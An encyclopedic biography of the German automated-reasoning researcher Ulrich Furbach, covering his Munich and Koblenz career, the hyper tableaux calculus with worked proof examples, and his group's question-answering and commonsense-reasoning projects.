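# Ulrich Furbach: automated reasoning, everyday reasoning and the ethics of robots

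## Career in Munich and Koblenz

Ulrich Furbach is a retired German professor of artificial intelligence who held a chair at the University of Koblenz, formerly Koblenz-Landau, from 1990. He works in automated reasoning, which builds programs that draw logical conclusions or find proofs without human help. In 1996 he, Peter Baumgartner and Ilkka Niemelä introduced hyper tableaux, a method for searching for proofs by computer. He later applied such programs to question answering and everyday reasoning. He has also written on the cultural history of robots with Ulrike Barthelmeß, a humanities scholar. In 2013 they argued that robots do not need Asimov's laws, three fictional rules that require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority.

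### How a program proves something

A theorem prover is a program that takes assumptions and a statement and tries to prove that the statement follows from them. Both are usually written in first-order logic, the standard formal language for describing objects, their properties and their relations, using "all" and "some". Many provers begin by turning everything into clauses, which are rules of the form "if all of these hold, then at least one of those holds". If the first half of a clause is empty, the second half holds unconditionally. If the second half is empty, the conditions in the first half cannot all be true together.

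Suppose that a fire alarm is ringing in a library. Four clauses describe the situation (the sign ∨ means "or"):

1. If the alarm rings in a building x, then there is a fire or a drill in x: alarm(x) → fire(x) ∨ drill(x).
2. If there is a drill in x, then the caretaker of x knows about it: drill(x) → knows(x).
3. The alarm rings in the library: → alarm(library).
4. The caretaker of the library knows of no drill: knows(library) → .

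Most provers of this type work by refutation. To prove that there is a fire in the library, they add the negation of that statement to the assumptions and look for a contradiction. The negation is a fifth clause, fire(library) → , which rules out a fire. The prover substitutes the library for x in clause 1. The alarm rings there, so there is a fire or a drill. Clause 5 excludes the fire, so there is a drill. By clause 2 the caretaker then knows about it, but clause 4 excludes that. The five clauses cannot all be true, so if the first four are true, the fifth is false and there is a fire in the library.

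Someone standing in the library might suspect a faulty alarm instead, but clause 1 allows the prover only two causes. Without clause 4 there is no contradiction, because a drill that the caretaker knows about makes all the remaining clauses true. Logicians call the description of such a situation a model, and a model shows that the statement does not follow.

With five clauses the search is trivial. With thousands, nearly every combination does not help the proof, and most of the work of designing a prover is keeping it from taking useless steps. First-order logic also has a limit that no technique can remove. If the statement follows, a complete prover will find the refutation given enough time and memory, but if it does not follow, the search may never stop.

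### Munich: the disputed subject

Furbach came to theorem provers through programming. He took his diploma in informatics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and worked as a research assistant at the Hochschule der Bundeswehr, the armed forces' university in the same city. In the late 1970s he began attending the weekly meetings of a small TUM group around Wolfgang Bibel, who wanted to use a theorem prover to derive computer programs from logical descriptions. The main account of these years, Bibel and Furbach (2018), in *Formierung eines Forschungsgebiets*, dates the contact from 1977. Most of the information about his later career comes from the CV published by the University of Koblenz. Furbach is therefore the source for much of this account, though outside records confirm several of the main points.

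Furbach received his doctorate from the Bundeswehr university in 1983 with a thesis on transformation rules for nondeterministic recursive function definitions, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Ulrich Furbach*. A recursive definition defines a function in terms of the same function on a smaller input. For example, the length of a list is zero if the list is empty, and otherwise one more than the length of the list without its first item. A transformation rule turns such a definition into another that does the same job, typically faster. Nondeterministic definitions permit several correct results ("pick any item from the list"), so one must first settle what "the same job" means. The topic was close to Bibel's. Furbach's earliest paper in the bibliography dblp, under *Ulrich Furbach*, is a 1978 paper on strategies for the synthesis of algorithms, written with Bibel and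 Joachim Schreiber, the first member of Bibel's staff.

The group Furbach had joined was in serious trouble with its university. Bibel had submitted a thesis on programming in the language of predicate logic for his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship. On 4 May 1977 the qualified members of the mathematics faculty council voted, with no votes against, to discontinue the procedure, and two weeks later the dean informed Bibel without giving substantive reasons. The historians Rudolf Seising and Frank Dittmann recount the episode in their introduction to Bibel and Furbach and quote the review by Friedrich L. Bauer, a founder of German computer science and the dominant professor in Munich. Bauer held that an applied science must look for the most efficient solution, or at least one more efficient than those already known, and that Bibel's plan to automate programming violated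 this principle. He also complained that Bibel tried to persuade when he should have given proofs.

The first objection has some merit, because a program that a machine derives from a logical description can be correct and still be hopelessly slow. Little of the plan existed as working software, either. Klaus Hörnig implemented Bibel's approach between 1979 and 1982, but Bibel and Furbach themselves describe the result as a feasibility study with sample versions of the main components. Being unfinished did not make the work unscientific, though, and the consequences went well beyond one man's thesis. Bibel lost contact with advanced students. His staff saw no prospect of a doctorate at TUM, and Hörnig took his at Munich's other university. Furbach was employed by the Bundeswehr university, so he did not depend on the TUM professors.

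Bibel and Furbach attribute the hostility mainly to the origins of German computer science. Its founders were mostly mathematicians and engineers who valued the computer as a fast calculator, and they filled the committees that distributed federal money. The national research programme of 1971 to 1975 financed 112 groups, none of them for AI. Bibel's superior Klaus Samelson also used the Lighthill report, a very negative British assessment of AI research from the early 1970s, as an argument against Bibel's interests. Bibel and Furbach also cite the power of German professors over their staff, which in Bauer's case meant as many as 30 people at his chair.

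This is the losing side's version of the quarrel, and Seising and Dittmann are open about that. They describe the book as a document of personal experience that runs against the mainstream history of computing in Munich. They also report that researchers in language and image processing, who also worked on AI, largely escaped such fights and had the support of their institute heads. Many of these researchers worked outside computer science departments. Researchers in theorem proving were often assistants to the professors who thought their subject worthless, so the conflict was about departments and authority as well as science.

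### What changed, and who led the group

Money from abroad did much to improve the situation. In the early 1980s Japan started its Fifth Generation project, a large state programme to develop new computers based on the logic programming language Prolog. In Prolog a programmer writes clauses, and the machine runs the program by searching for a proof. The European Community responded with its own research programme, ESPRIT, and the German research ministry followed. Bibel's group, which had been tiny, raised about 7 million Deutschmarks for ten projects and by 1987 had 15 full-time staff.

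The turning point at TUM came in 1983, when Eike Jessen became the first professor of informatics there who owed nothing to Bauer. Jessen became director of the institute and, probably together with the university's president, found the group rooms far from the rest of the department. The federal post office at first refused to give the group a telephone system because the group could not promise to exist for another ten years.

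Furbach took part in the boom through ALPES (Advanced Logical Program Environments), an ESPRIT project that ran from 1985 to 1989. He was first responsible for the Bundeswehr university's share and then moved to the TUM group. The project's partners spent about 90 person-years on a prototype workbench for Prolog programmers, with tools for constructing, transforming, analysing and debugging programs. The Munich group, which received about 1.5 million marks of the funding, also developed a language that combined logic and functional programming. A functional program computes one value from given inputs, so a program for joining lists takes two lists and returns the combined one. A logic program for the same task states how the three lists are related, and can also run backwards to find all the pairs of lists that combine into a given list. Furbach had already worked on combining the two styles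 in a 1986 paper with Steffen Hölldobler, and the combination became the subject of a book in 1991.

Bibel, who had failed to obtain a professorship near Munich, left for Vancouver in the summer of 1987. The sources disagree on when Furbach became head of the group. His CV at the University of Koblenz lists him as its director from 1987 to 1990. According to Bibel and Furbach, Josef Schneeberger became leader in May 1987, Furbach received an ALPES post on 1 October of that year on the understanding that he would take over, and the group made him Schneeberger's successor at its meeting of 1 February 1988. The CV probably counts from the start of the ALPES post. Jessen remained formally responsible for the group throughout, but acted more as a fatherly adviser than as a head of department.

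By then AI had become respectable at TUM. Wilfried Brauer, who had promoted the subject in Hamburg, held a chair at TUM with AI in its title, and Bernd Radig, an AI researcher, held another. When the university applied for a large collaborative research centre on parallel computing, its computer scientists invited the group to contribute a project on running theorem provers on many processors at once. The centre opened in January 1990. That year TUM, which had turned Bibel away, granted Furbach his habilitation, with Brauer and Jessen among the reviewers. The change came too late for Bibel, who was a professor in Darmstadt by 1988. He had proposed the new Bavarian research centre for knowledge-based systems, but it did not include his old group.

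The group outlasted both men and closed in 2007. Its prover SETHEO won the first annual world competition for theorem provers. Christian Suttner, a member of the group, and Geoff Sutcliffe started the TPTP collection of test problems, which is still the standard benchmark for such systems.

### Koblenz

Furbach took up the Koblenz professorship in 1990, and Bertram Fronhöfer succeeded him in Munich that October. The AI group Furbach led in Koblenz was his base for the next three decades and produced the theorem provers he is known for. From 2000 to 2003 he also directed the university's Institute for Knowledge Media. His papers from that time include several on "living books", which apply automated reasoning to personalised documents.

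The company wizAI solutions, a spin-off of the university with Furbach as co-founder and co-owner, has sold networked information systems since 2006. Margret Groß-Hardt and Markus Maron were its managing directors in 2009, when it won a regional prize for start-ups, according to a company announcement on PresseBox. Both had written papers with Furbach, Groß-Hardt on the living books and Maron on location-based information systems, so the firm grew rather directly out of the research group. Its later products include knowledge management systems and digital signage. Furbach has led its part in publicly funded projects, including one from 2021 to 2024 on machine learning for university dance education.

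### Offices and honours

Furbach held office in most of the bodies that organise his field. His first post came in 1989, when the German Informatics Society (GI) combined its groups on deduction and related subjects into a committee on inference systems. The committee elected him speaker, which gave him a seat on the board of the society's AI division. He later became speaker of the whole division, and in that role he wrote the annual reports for 1999 (Furbach 2000, *Jahresbericht 1999 des Sprechers des FB1 der GI*) and 2000. This is presumably the post listed in his CV as "speaker of the German AI Society".

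Furbach's CV lists him as president of CADE Inc., the organisation behind the Conference on Automated Deduction, and as vice-president of the Association for Automated Reasoning, to which CADE Inc. belongs. It gives no dates for either office. He was probably president of CADE Inc., a role that includes heading its board of trustees, before 2004, because other people held the office from 2004 to 2016. Franz Baader was president from 2004 to 2009 and again from 2011 to 2013, according to the International Center for Computational Logic's *Aktivitaet2025*, and Maria Paola Bonacina's *Service to the profession* covers 2009 to 2011 and 2013 to 2016.

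He also sat on the board of ECCAI (now EurAI), the umbrella body of Europe's national AI societies, which runs the main European AI conference. Bibel had helped found it in 1982.

Furbach chaired TC 12, the AI committee of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), from 2015 to 2018, according to the committee's chronology. The committee has members from 33 national computer societies, according to its *Welcome* page, and works through specialised groups on subjects such as machine learning and knowledge representation. When he stepped down, the committee thanked him in *IFIP TC 12 New Chair* (2019) for consolidating it and its working groups and strengthening their place in the AI community.

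The Gesellschaft für Informatik elected Furbach a fellow in 2011, for artificial intelligence (*GI Fellows alphabetisch*, 2016). The society gives this honour for outstanding technical and scientific work or for service to the society or to computing in general. Furbach is also an ECCAI fellow, though his CV gives no date. That fellowship is harder to get because, according to Ben-Gurion University (2021), fellows may make up at most 3 per cent of the combined membership of the national societies.

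### Retirement and recent work

Furbach had retired by 2018, when Bibel and Furbach described him as a professor in retirement who was still running a nationally funded research project on everyday reasoning. Neither the CV nor the 2018 history gives the date of his retirement. The project lasted until February 2022. A press release for his 2019 book with Barthelmeß, on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, still lists him as head of the Koblenz AI group, while the profile *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Furbach* on a research portal for Rhineland-Palatinate lists him as a Senior Research Professor. He is also an adjunct professor at the Vellore Institute of Technology in India.

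His most recent larger publication is a German introduction to AI for schoolteachers, which he edited with Emanuel Kitzelmann, Tilman Michaeli and Ute Schmid in 2024. He and the logician Christoph Benzmüller wrote its chapter on drawing conclusions from knowledge, and he wrote another with Barthelmeß and Uwe Lorenz on how AI relates to other school subjects. That year he also co-wrote an obituary of Christian Freksa, a colleague from the Munich group. As of November 2025, dblp listed no later publications by him.

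## Hyper tableaux and the Koblenz theorem provers

A hyper tableau organises reasoning by cases as a tree. If a ringing alarm means a fire or a drill, for example, one branch assumes a fire and another assumes a drill. Each branch lists the facts that hold in its case. A program extends the branches until every one contains a contradiction, which gives a proof, or until one is complete without a contradiction, which gives a model.

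### The calculus

In 1996 Baumgartner, Furbach and Niemelä, in *Hyper Tableaux*, gave the method a single rule of inference. Write a clause as B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ → A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ, where the Bs are conditions and the As are alternatives. The tree starts as a bare root, and each step works as follows:

1. The program picks an open branch and a clause.
2. It looks for values of the variables that make every condition true on that branch. A condition is true there if it matches a fact on the branch or is a special case of one. Among the suitable values, the program takes the most general.
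3. It attaches one new node to the end of the branch for each alternative, so a clause with three alternatives splits the branch into three.

A clause with no alternatives closes the branch, because the facts there contradict it. In the formal definition the negated conditions also become nodes, but the branches ending in them close at once. If all branches are closed, the clauses are contradictory. An open branch describes a situation in which the facts on the branch and their special cases are true and everything else is false. The branch is finished when all the clauses are true in that situation, and no further step can then close it.

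Take four statements: Tweety is a bird, every bird flies or is a penguin, penguins swim, and Tweety does not fly. To prove that Tweety swims, the program adds the negation as clause 5:

1. → bird(tweety)
2. bird(x) → flies(x) ∨ penguin(x)
3. penguin(x) → swims(x)
4. flies(tweety) →
5. swims(tweety) →

Clause 1 has no conditions, so bird(tweety) goes on the tree first. This fact satisfies the condition of clause 2 with x = tweety, so the branch splits. On the left, Tweety flies, and clause 4 closes the branch. On the right, Tweety is a penguin, clause 3 adds that Tweety swims, and clause 5 closes that branch too.

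```
              bird(tweety)
             /            \
   flies(tweety)      penguin(tweety)
   closed by 4              |
                       swims(tweety)
                       closed by 5
```

Both cases are impossible, so Tweety swims.

Without clause 4, the left branch stays open and contains only bird(tweety) and flies(tweety). Clause 1 is true there, and clause 2 is true because Tweety flies. Clause 3 is true because nothing is a penguin, and clause 5 is true because nothing swims. The branch is therefore finished. It describes a flying bird that does not swim, which is a model of the first three clauses in which the conclusion is false. The program can stop here without examining the penguin branch.

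The program never has to undo a step, whatever order it chooses. The order only has to be fair, which roughly means that the program doesn't postpone any useful step forever. Baumgartner, Furbach and Niemelä proved that every fair search through a contradictory set of clauses ends with a closed tree after finitely many steps. Their program achieves fairness by limiting the complexity of the expressions it may build and raising the limit whenever no more steps are possible within it. If the clauses contain no function symbols (such as "the mother of"), the search always ends with either a proof or a model.

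### Variables shared between alternatives

Clause 2 cannot simply be split into its two alternatives, because x occurs in both. Every whole number is even or odd, but it does not follow that all are even or that all are odd. A program that split even(x) ∨ odd(x) into these two cases would close both branches and wrongly refute a true statement.

The 1996 calculus therefore replaces a variable shared between alternatives with a concrete value before it splits, which is called a purifying substitution. With the value 7, for example, one branch gets even(7) and the other gets odd(7). A variable that occurs in only one alternative can stay general. The Tweety example needs no such substitution, because the match with bird(tweety) has already fixed x.

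When nothing has fixed the variable, the program has to try concrete values one by one, and with function symbols there are infinitely many. In *Loop-Detection in Hyper-Tableaux*, Stolzenburg counted this guessing among the method's major weaknesses. In *Constrained Hyper Tableaux*, van Eijck called the substitutions "awkward" and replaced them with constraints on the variables. Baumgartner himself published a version in 1998 that derives the values from matches between clauses. Baumgartner, Pelzer and Furbach (2008) still used the guessing in *The Hyper Tableaux Calculus with Equality*, though they called it "obviously inefficient". They kept it because the variables on a branch then remain fully general, which makes it easier to add efficient reasoning about equations.

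### Gains and costs

An ordinary analytic tableau also proceeds by cases, but it can split clause 2 into three branches before anything is known about birds: x is not a bird, x flies, or x is a penguin. In many such systems, a variable stands for one unknown value throughout the tree, so a choice that closes one branch can keep another from closing, and programs often have to backtrack. Hyper tableaux avoid both problems but require the guessing.

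The idea of dealing with all the conditions in one step comes from hyperresolution, which J. A. Robinson introduced in 1965. Hyperresolution does not split. From clauses 1 and 2 it derives the clause "Tweety flies or is a penguin" and adds it to the set of clauses. It can leave shared variables without values, so it doesn't have to guess them, but the set can become enormous, and the program has to search it for superfluous clauses. A hyper tableau prover can discard a closed part of the tree. The two methods coincide when no clause has more than one alternative.

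Baumgartner, Furbach and Niemelä compared a prototype written in Prolog with OTTER, a leading resolution prover of the time. OTTER was about eight times as fast on problems where both did essentially the same work, which mostly reflects the quality of the programming. On one set of clauses that had a model, the prototype finished in 0.4 seconds and OTTER in 17, after storing more than 1,500 clauses. On another, the prototype took 4.1 seconds, while OTTER had found no answer after half an hour. OTTER did better in group theory, where one proof took it 0.3 seconds and the prototype 58. The three researchers admit that the comparison was not entirely fair to OTTER, because they sometimes switched off its special treatment of equations.

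Splitting can also waste a lot of time. In one logic puzzle, the program can apply a clause with seven alternatives, one for each day of the week, at almost any point. The prototype uses level cut to avoid unnecessary splits. If a branch closes without using the fact that the split added to it, the split was unnecessary, and the program deletes the sibling branches. Level cut and a lesser refinement reduced the time for the puzzle from 1,837 seconds to 3.7.

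Rainer Manthey and François Bry's prover SATCHMO (1988) already worked forward from facts and split on alternatives, but it put only concrete facts on its branches. An earlier version of this approach, by Brown in 1978, received less attention than it deserved, according to *Hyper Tableaux* in the Handbook of Automated Reasoning. The Koblenz group's contribution was to keep general facts general wherever possible and to prove that the resulting method is complete.

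### Model elimination without contrapositives

Two years earlier, Baumgartner and Furbach had worked on reasoning by cases in model elimination, a method Donald Loveland published in 1968. It runs in the opposite direction, starting from the statement to be proved and working back towards the facts. To show that Tweety swims, it tries to show that Tweety is a penguin.

The same clause also has a reversed reading, its contrapositive, in which one shows that something is not a penguin by showing that it does not swim. A clause with five parts can be read in five ways, and standard model elimination needs all of them. Many lead the search to goals that have little to do with the question. Baumgartner and Furbach, in *Model Elimination Without Contrapositives* (1994), showed that a small change makes the reversed readings unnecessary. Suppose that the program uses clause 2 to show that Tweety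 is a penguin. This leaves the other alternative, that Tweety flies. The program then restarts by returning to the original goal and proving it again with the assumption that Tweety flies. Clause 4 contradicts this assumption, which completes the proof.

Mathematicians often split a proof into cases. To prove that x² is positive whenever x is not zero, for example, they treat positive and negative x separately. The new method, in a Koblenz prover called PROTEIN, proved this in 0.7 seconds, while a conventional model elimination prover took 2.4. On a harder theorem from real analysis, one variant took 7.4 seconds, against 87 for SETHEO, the prover of Furbach's old group in Munich. But restarts can repeat work, and on the steamroller, a standard puzzle, the restart method took 9.9 seconds and SETHEO 0.18. Some variants let the user choose which alternative of a clause the program may aim for.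 On the theorem about x², a bad choice raised the time from 0.8 seconds to 46.

A hyper tableau prover searches forward and may derive many unnecessary facts, whereas a backward search stays closer to the question. But when the forward search finds no proof, it can produce a model, and the later Koblenz applications depended on such models.

### From KRHyper to Hyper

Most of the people who designed the calculus did not write the later programs. Christoph Wernhard presented KRHyper, the first of these, in 2003. Thomas Kleemann and Alex Sinner moved part of it to mobile devices, where it matched user profiles. Björn Pelzer and Wernhard then built E-KRHyper, which Furbach's later papers usually call Hyper. Pelzer and Wernhard thank Baumgartner and Furbach in *System Description* (2007) for help with implementing the calculus.

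KRHyper was meant to run inside other software. In the living books Furbach worked on in the early 2000s, a reader could ask for everything she needed to prepare for an exam on integrals, except what she already knew. The system held 50 to 100 rules and more than 12,000 facts about three textbooks, and the model KRHyper computed determined which passages went into the new document. Baumgartner, Furbach and colleagues explain in *KRHyper Inside* that the model itself was the answer here, so a yes or no would have been of little use.

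The program also went beyond classical logic by treating certain statements as false if it could not derive them. If a reader claimed to know a whole chapter but marked one passage in it as unknown, a cautious rule counted that passage as unknown. A large German bank used KRHyper in a similar way to manage press articles. The bank's staff found the language for concepts and queries very hard, even with a graphical interface, and the developers began to redesign the system to hide the logic.

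KRHyper had no special method for equations. A prover can treat equality as an ordinary relation, but it then needs extra clauses (for example, that equals can replace equals) that produce huge numbers of useless facts. *Hyper tableaux with equality* (Baumgartner, Furbach and Pelzer, 2007) introduced a calculus that borrows a technique called superposition from resolution provers. The calculus uses equations mainly to replace complicated expressions with simpler ones, and it uses only equations established on the current branch.

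This sometimes also greatly reduces the guessing. Suppose f(a) = a and g(a) = a. Any expression built from a, f and g then reduces to a, however long it is, so a is the only value worth trying for a shared variable. In their 2008 paper, Baumgartner and colleagues give an example of this kind on which E-KRHyper finishes while SPASS, an established superposition prover, derives ever longer clauses.

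The new calculus required about 10,500 more lines of code, an increase of 79 per cent, and made the program 24 per cent slower on problems without equations. With a limit of six minutes per problem, E-KRHyper solved 2,225 of 6,250 problems from the TPTP collection, or 36 per cent. It found 77 per cent of its proofs in under a second.

E-KRHyper's competition results were weak. At the annual contest of theorem provers, held on 17 July 2007 (Sutcliffe 2007, *The CADE-21 ATP System Competition (CASC-21)*), it solved 38 of the 200 problems in the division for clauses and came ninth of ten. The winner, Vampire, solved 182, and OTTER, which represented the state of the art of about 1996, solved 41. In the results TPTP published, E-KRHyper solved none of the 30 purely equational problems, so the new calculus had not made it competitive there. It did better on problems that reduce to a finite number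 of cases, solving 74 of 100, though the best prover solved 98. In the half of that division where the clauses had a model, it solved 31 of 50, five more than that year's Vampire.

By late 2026, the most prominent machine-made proofs came from large AI models. One example is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* and which has a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Provers like Vampire and E-KRHyper are now specialist tools, best suited to narrower questions already stated in logic and to cases where the user wants a logical model if the proof fails.

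### Description logics and web ontologies

The calculus had its widest influence in reasoning about ontologies. An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject such as medicine, with statements like "every viral pneumonia is a pneumonia caused by a virus". Ontologies usually rely on description logics, which are languages for concepts (pneumonia, virus) and for relations between two things (caused by), known as roles. These logics are deliberately less expressive than first-order logic, so that reasoning methods can always reach an answer, given enough time and memory. They underlie OWL, the standard ontology language of the web.

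Most programs for this task used ordinary tableaux, and Motik, Shearer and Horrocks (2009), in *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics*, identify two reasons why they were slow. The first is unnecessary guessing. One example is a set of nested boxes with the rule that a box is contaminated if it contains something contaminated. The innermost box is contaminated, but the outermost is declared clean. An ordinary tableau turns the rule into a choice for every box, which either holds nothing contaminated or is itself contaminated. If the program considers the boxes in a bad order, each revised guess forces it to reconsider others, and the work grows exponentially. A hyper tableau applies the rule only where its conditions already hold, so the contamination spreads outwards one box at a time and reaches the box declared clean without guessing.

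The other problem is size, because if every person has a parent who is a person, a program can go on inventing ancestors forever. Tableau programs for description logics already used blocking, which means they stop expanding an individual that resembles an earlier one closely enough. The 1996 calculus had no blocking, and Motik and his colleagues added it. In their version the earlier individual can be anywhere in the model and need not be an ancestor, which can keep models much smaller. They also allowed clauses to state that a related individual exists, and they simplified a troublesome rule for concepts that name particular individuals. Their branches hold facts only about specific individuals, so the program no longer has to guess values for shared variables.

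Motik and colleagues first presented their program HermiT in 2007. It could sort the concepts of several ontologies that, to their knowledge, no other program could handle. On GALEN and SNOMED CT, two large medical ontologies, the method requires no guessing between alternatives. Koblenz deserves only part of the credit for this success, because Motik and colleagues name hyperresolution alongside hyper tableaux as a basis of their method and developed the improved blocking themselves.

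The Koblenz group in turn later extended Hyper to accept the type of clause that the HermiT group had developed. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) report in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* that the extended prover can decide every problem in SHIQ, a description logic with counting and reversible roles. They used it to test ethical codes for robots. There is no such guarantee in ordinary first-order logic. Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon (2020) report in *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* that Hyper usually ran out of time on everyday questions with large amounts of background knowledge. It then left an unfinished branch, which partially describes a situation in which the statements might be true.

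## Question answering and everyday reasoning

From the late 2000s until 2022, Furbach's group tried to make a theorem prover useful for ordinary language. Its first large system for this, LogAnswer, answered questions in German on any subject, using the text of the German Wikipedia. *Logic-Based Question Answering* (Furbach, Glöckner and colleagues, 2010) describes this joint project of the universities of Hagen and Koblenz. Ingo Glöckner and Hermann Helbig in Hagen worked on the language and the knowledge base, and Furbach and Björn Pelzer in Koblenz worked on the reasoning.

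Anyone who reads that Mont Blanc rises 4,810 metres above sea level can say how high it is. Pelzer (2013) points out in *Automated Reasoning Embedded in Question Answering* that this takes a small inference from "rises" to "high", which most readers don't notice making. A program that only matches words can miss the answer, and researchers hoped a prover would supply such inferences.

### One question through LogAnswer

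In *Deduction Based Question Answering and its Application*, Furbach, Pelzer and colleagues trace how the LogAnswer system handles the question "Rudy Giuliani was mayor of which US city?" LogAnswer first compares the question with passages it has analysed in advance. It counts the words that match, the words that do not, and any missing names. A decision tree, a series of simple tests learned from examples, turns these counts into a score. The 200 highest-scoring passages go to the prover, including one that mentions "the later mayor of New York, Rudolph Giuliani".

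The Hagen software represents both texts as networks of concepts and relations, which LogAnswer uses in the form of first-order logic. The question becomes nine conditions on an unknown object called FOCUS. For example, FOCUS is a US city, someone connected with it is a mayor, and that person's first name is Rudy. The prover assumes that nothing meets all nine conditions and tries to refute this from the passage and the background knowledge. If it succeeds, the value it found for FOCUS is the answer.

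Here the strict proof fails. LogAnswer then relaxes the question by dropping conditions, and after two relaxations the prover finds a proof in which FOCUS is New York. The dropped conditions are presumably the name Rudy, because the passage has Rudolph, and the requirement that the place be a US city, which the passage does not state. A second decision tree ranks the proofs from all the passages based on how many conditions the prover skipped, whether the answer is of the right type, and how well the passage scored at the start. The user sees the best three or five answers, depending on the version, each with its passage.

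The text base held 29.1 million sentences, and the background knowledge consisted of about 12,000 rules and facts. *Cognitive Systems and Question Answering* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) says that all 29.1 million sentences had been translated into logic, while the talk by Furbach and colleagues gives about 12 million. The target was a reply in about five seconds. With 200 passages and up to five relaxations for each, one question could require 1,000 extra proof attempts, each with more than 12,000 clauses. Just preparing the clauses for a fast search could take longer than the time allowed. But about 97 per cent of the clauses were the same in every attempt, so the prover could reuse much of its work.

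### Why strict proof fits badly

A proof needs every step, so if one rule is missing, or the software has misread one word of a passage, the prover finds no proof, even if a person would see the answer at once. A large collection of automatically translated text is full of such gaps and errors. It also contains much that is irrelevant to the question, and a prover can waste time drawing conclusions from it.

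Relaxation helps with the gaps but gives up the main advantage of a proof, because once the prover drops a condition, it proves the answer to an easier question. If it dropped the surname Giuliani, for example, a passage about another mayor named Rudy would also match. LogAnswer therefore needed the second ranking and chose its final answer statistically.

The follow-up project, RatioLog, looked for ways to choose answers more as a person would. In *The RatioLog Project*, Furbach, Schon and colleagues (2015) tried learning from earlier cases. They used 254 questions from the CLEF language-technology competitions and about 15,000 pairs of a question and a possible answer, which people had marked as good or bad. The program compared each new pair with the stored ones and used the result to help rank the answers. In the best setting, the top answer was correct for 61 per cent of questions, against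 58 per cent without the stored cases, a gain of only about eight correct answers. The mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a correct answer in first place, ½ for second place and so on, rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

The RatioLog researchers also tried to use a principle from human argument, that more specific information takes precedence. Birds normally fly, but emus do not, so if Tom is an emu, one should conclude that Tom does not fly. David Poole had given a formal version of this principle in 1985. The researchers found that his definition could rank one argument above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third. They corrected it and made it fast enough to use. It worked on the emu example, but it left almost all the answers to the 2008 CLEF questions incomparable, because the rules there were mostly about language and nothing marked which of them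 allowed exceptions. The measured improvement therefore came from learning. The project also experimented with deontic logic, the logic of obligation, by reading "birds normally fly" as "birds ought to fly".

### A dog at the vet

From 2018 to 2022, Koblenz and the Harz University of Applied Sciences worked together on the Cognitive Reasoning project (CoRg), which moved from facts to everyday judgement. The project's main test was the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a set of 1,000 questions published in 2011. In each one, a program reads a sentence and picks the likelier of two causes or effects. In question 65, a family took their dog to the veterinarian, and the program must choose whether the likelier cause is that the dog chewed on a bone or that it injured its paw.

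A program called KnEWS translates each of the three sentences into logic. "The dog chewed on a bone" becomes:

∃A (dog(A) ∧ ∃B, C (on(C, B) ∧ bone(B) ∧ agent(C, A) ∧ chew(C)))

In words, there are a dog A, a bone B and an act of chewing C, which A performs on B. Nothing here connects dogs with vets, so the prover needs background knowledge. Much of it comes from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts, many of them entered by people. An entry such as (dog, hasA, fur) becomes the statement that every dog has some fur. The translated network contains 2.9 million statements (axioms), far too many for Hyper to use at once, so the system has to select a subset. Even a single word can have many links. "Sun", for example, has 637 incoming and 1,000 outgoing links in ConceptNet (Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg 2019, *Using ConceptNet to Teach Common Sense to an Automated Theorem Prover*).

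The standard selection method, SInE, picks axioms that contain names from the question, and can then repeat this with the other names in those axioms. It favours rare names, because a very common one would bring in nearly every axiom. SInE does not use the meanings of the names. This is normal in logic, where replacing "dog" with "p" throughout changes nothing, but it wastes useful information when the names are English words.

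In 2019 Furbach and his colleagues therefore added word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Embeddings let the system also find axioms about words similar to those in the question. *Modeling Associative Reasoning Processes* (Schon, Furbach and Ragni, 2022) gives the example of "chew", for which the system finds the rare synonym "manducate".

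Hyper then builds its tree of cases. For the sentence about the bone, one branch makes the bone a plant, which contradicts an axiom, so that branch closes. In the branch that stays open, the dog is an animal and a carnivore, it is eating, and the bone is dog food. These conclusions are sensible, but they don't establish whether the family would go to the vet. A neural network therefore compares the words in the branch for the original sentence with those in the branches for the two possible causes, and picks the cause that fits better.

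### Unfinished branches

Schon and colleagues report that in applications of this type Hyper "very rarely managed to find a proof" within the limits. They consider this "not a disadvantage", because other parts of the system can use the inferences in the unfinished branch that Hyper leaves.

This reply has some merit for COPA. A dog that chewed on a bone is more likely to be content than injured, but it does not follow that the dog is content, so no amount of extra time would produce a proof. The reply is much weaker for LogAnswer, which took its answers from proofs and had to relax the question when it found none.

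The unfinished branches can also contain statements that the axioms rule out. A fact that Hyper adds after a split holds only in one of the cases, and with more time the prover might have closed that branch. Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg (2020) therefore call the result a "potential partial model" in *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning*.

The neural network also received only the words from the branch, without the structure that connected them, so it could not distinguish "a dog bit a man" from "a man bit a dog". The project's treatment of "not" shows how far it had moved from proof. In a story about someone who "was not good at math", KnEWS negated the whole phrase, so Hyper could derive nothing about mathematics. The researchers replaced "not good" with "bad" to give the network more words, although they knew that the two are not equivalent. Across 11,119 models, the number of empty ones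 fell from 164 to 46, but the average number of different words per model rose only from 18.8 to 19.4.

The inferences did not help in the published test. Siebert, Schon and Stolzenburg (2019), in *Commonsense Reasoning Using Theorem Proving and Machine Learning*, trained the network once on Hyper's output and once on the original sentences alone, and it did slightly better without Hyper.

| System | COPA questions correct |
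|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| CoRg with Hyper's inferences (2019) | 52.5% |
| CoRg network with the sentences only (2019) | 55.6% |
| Simple statistics of word co-occurrence (2011) | 58.8% |
| Systems entered in a 2012 competition | 60–65% |
| Best system on the SuperGLUE tests (2019) | almost 85% |
| Some large language models (2024) | nearly 100% |

CoRg scored close to 100 per cent on the training questions, so it had mostly memorised them. Siebert and colleagues blame a lack of training data and background knowledge. Both explanations are plausible. The version they tested used neither ConceptNet nor selection by word embeddings, and most of its background knowledge was about categories (a pond is a kind of lake). The unfinished branches were no use in this experiment, so describing them as "not a disadvantage" is too generous, but the result does not rule out that inferences from a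 prover could help.

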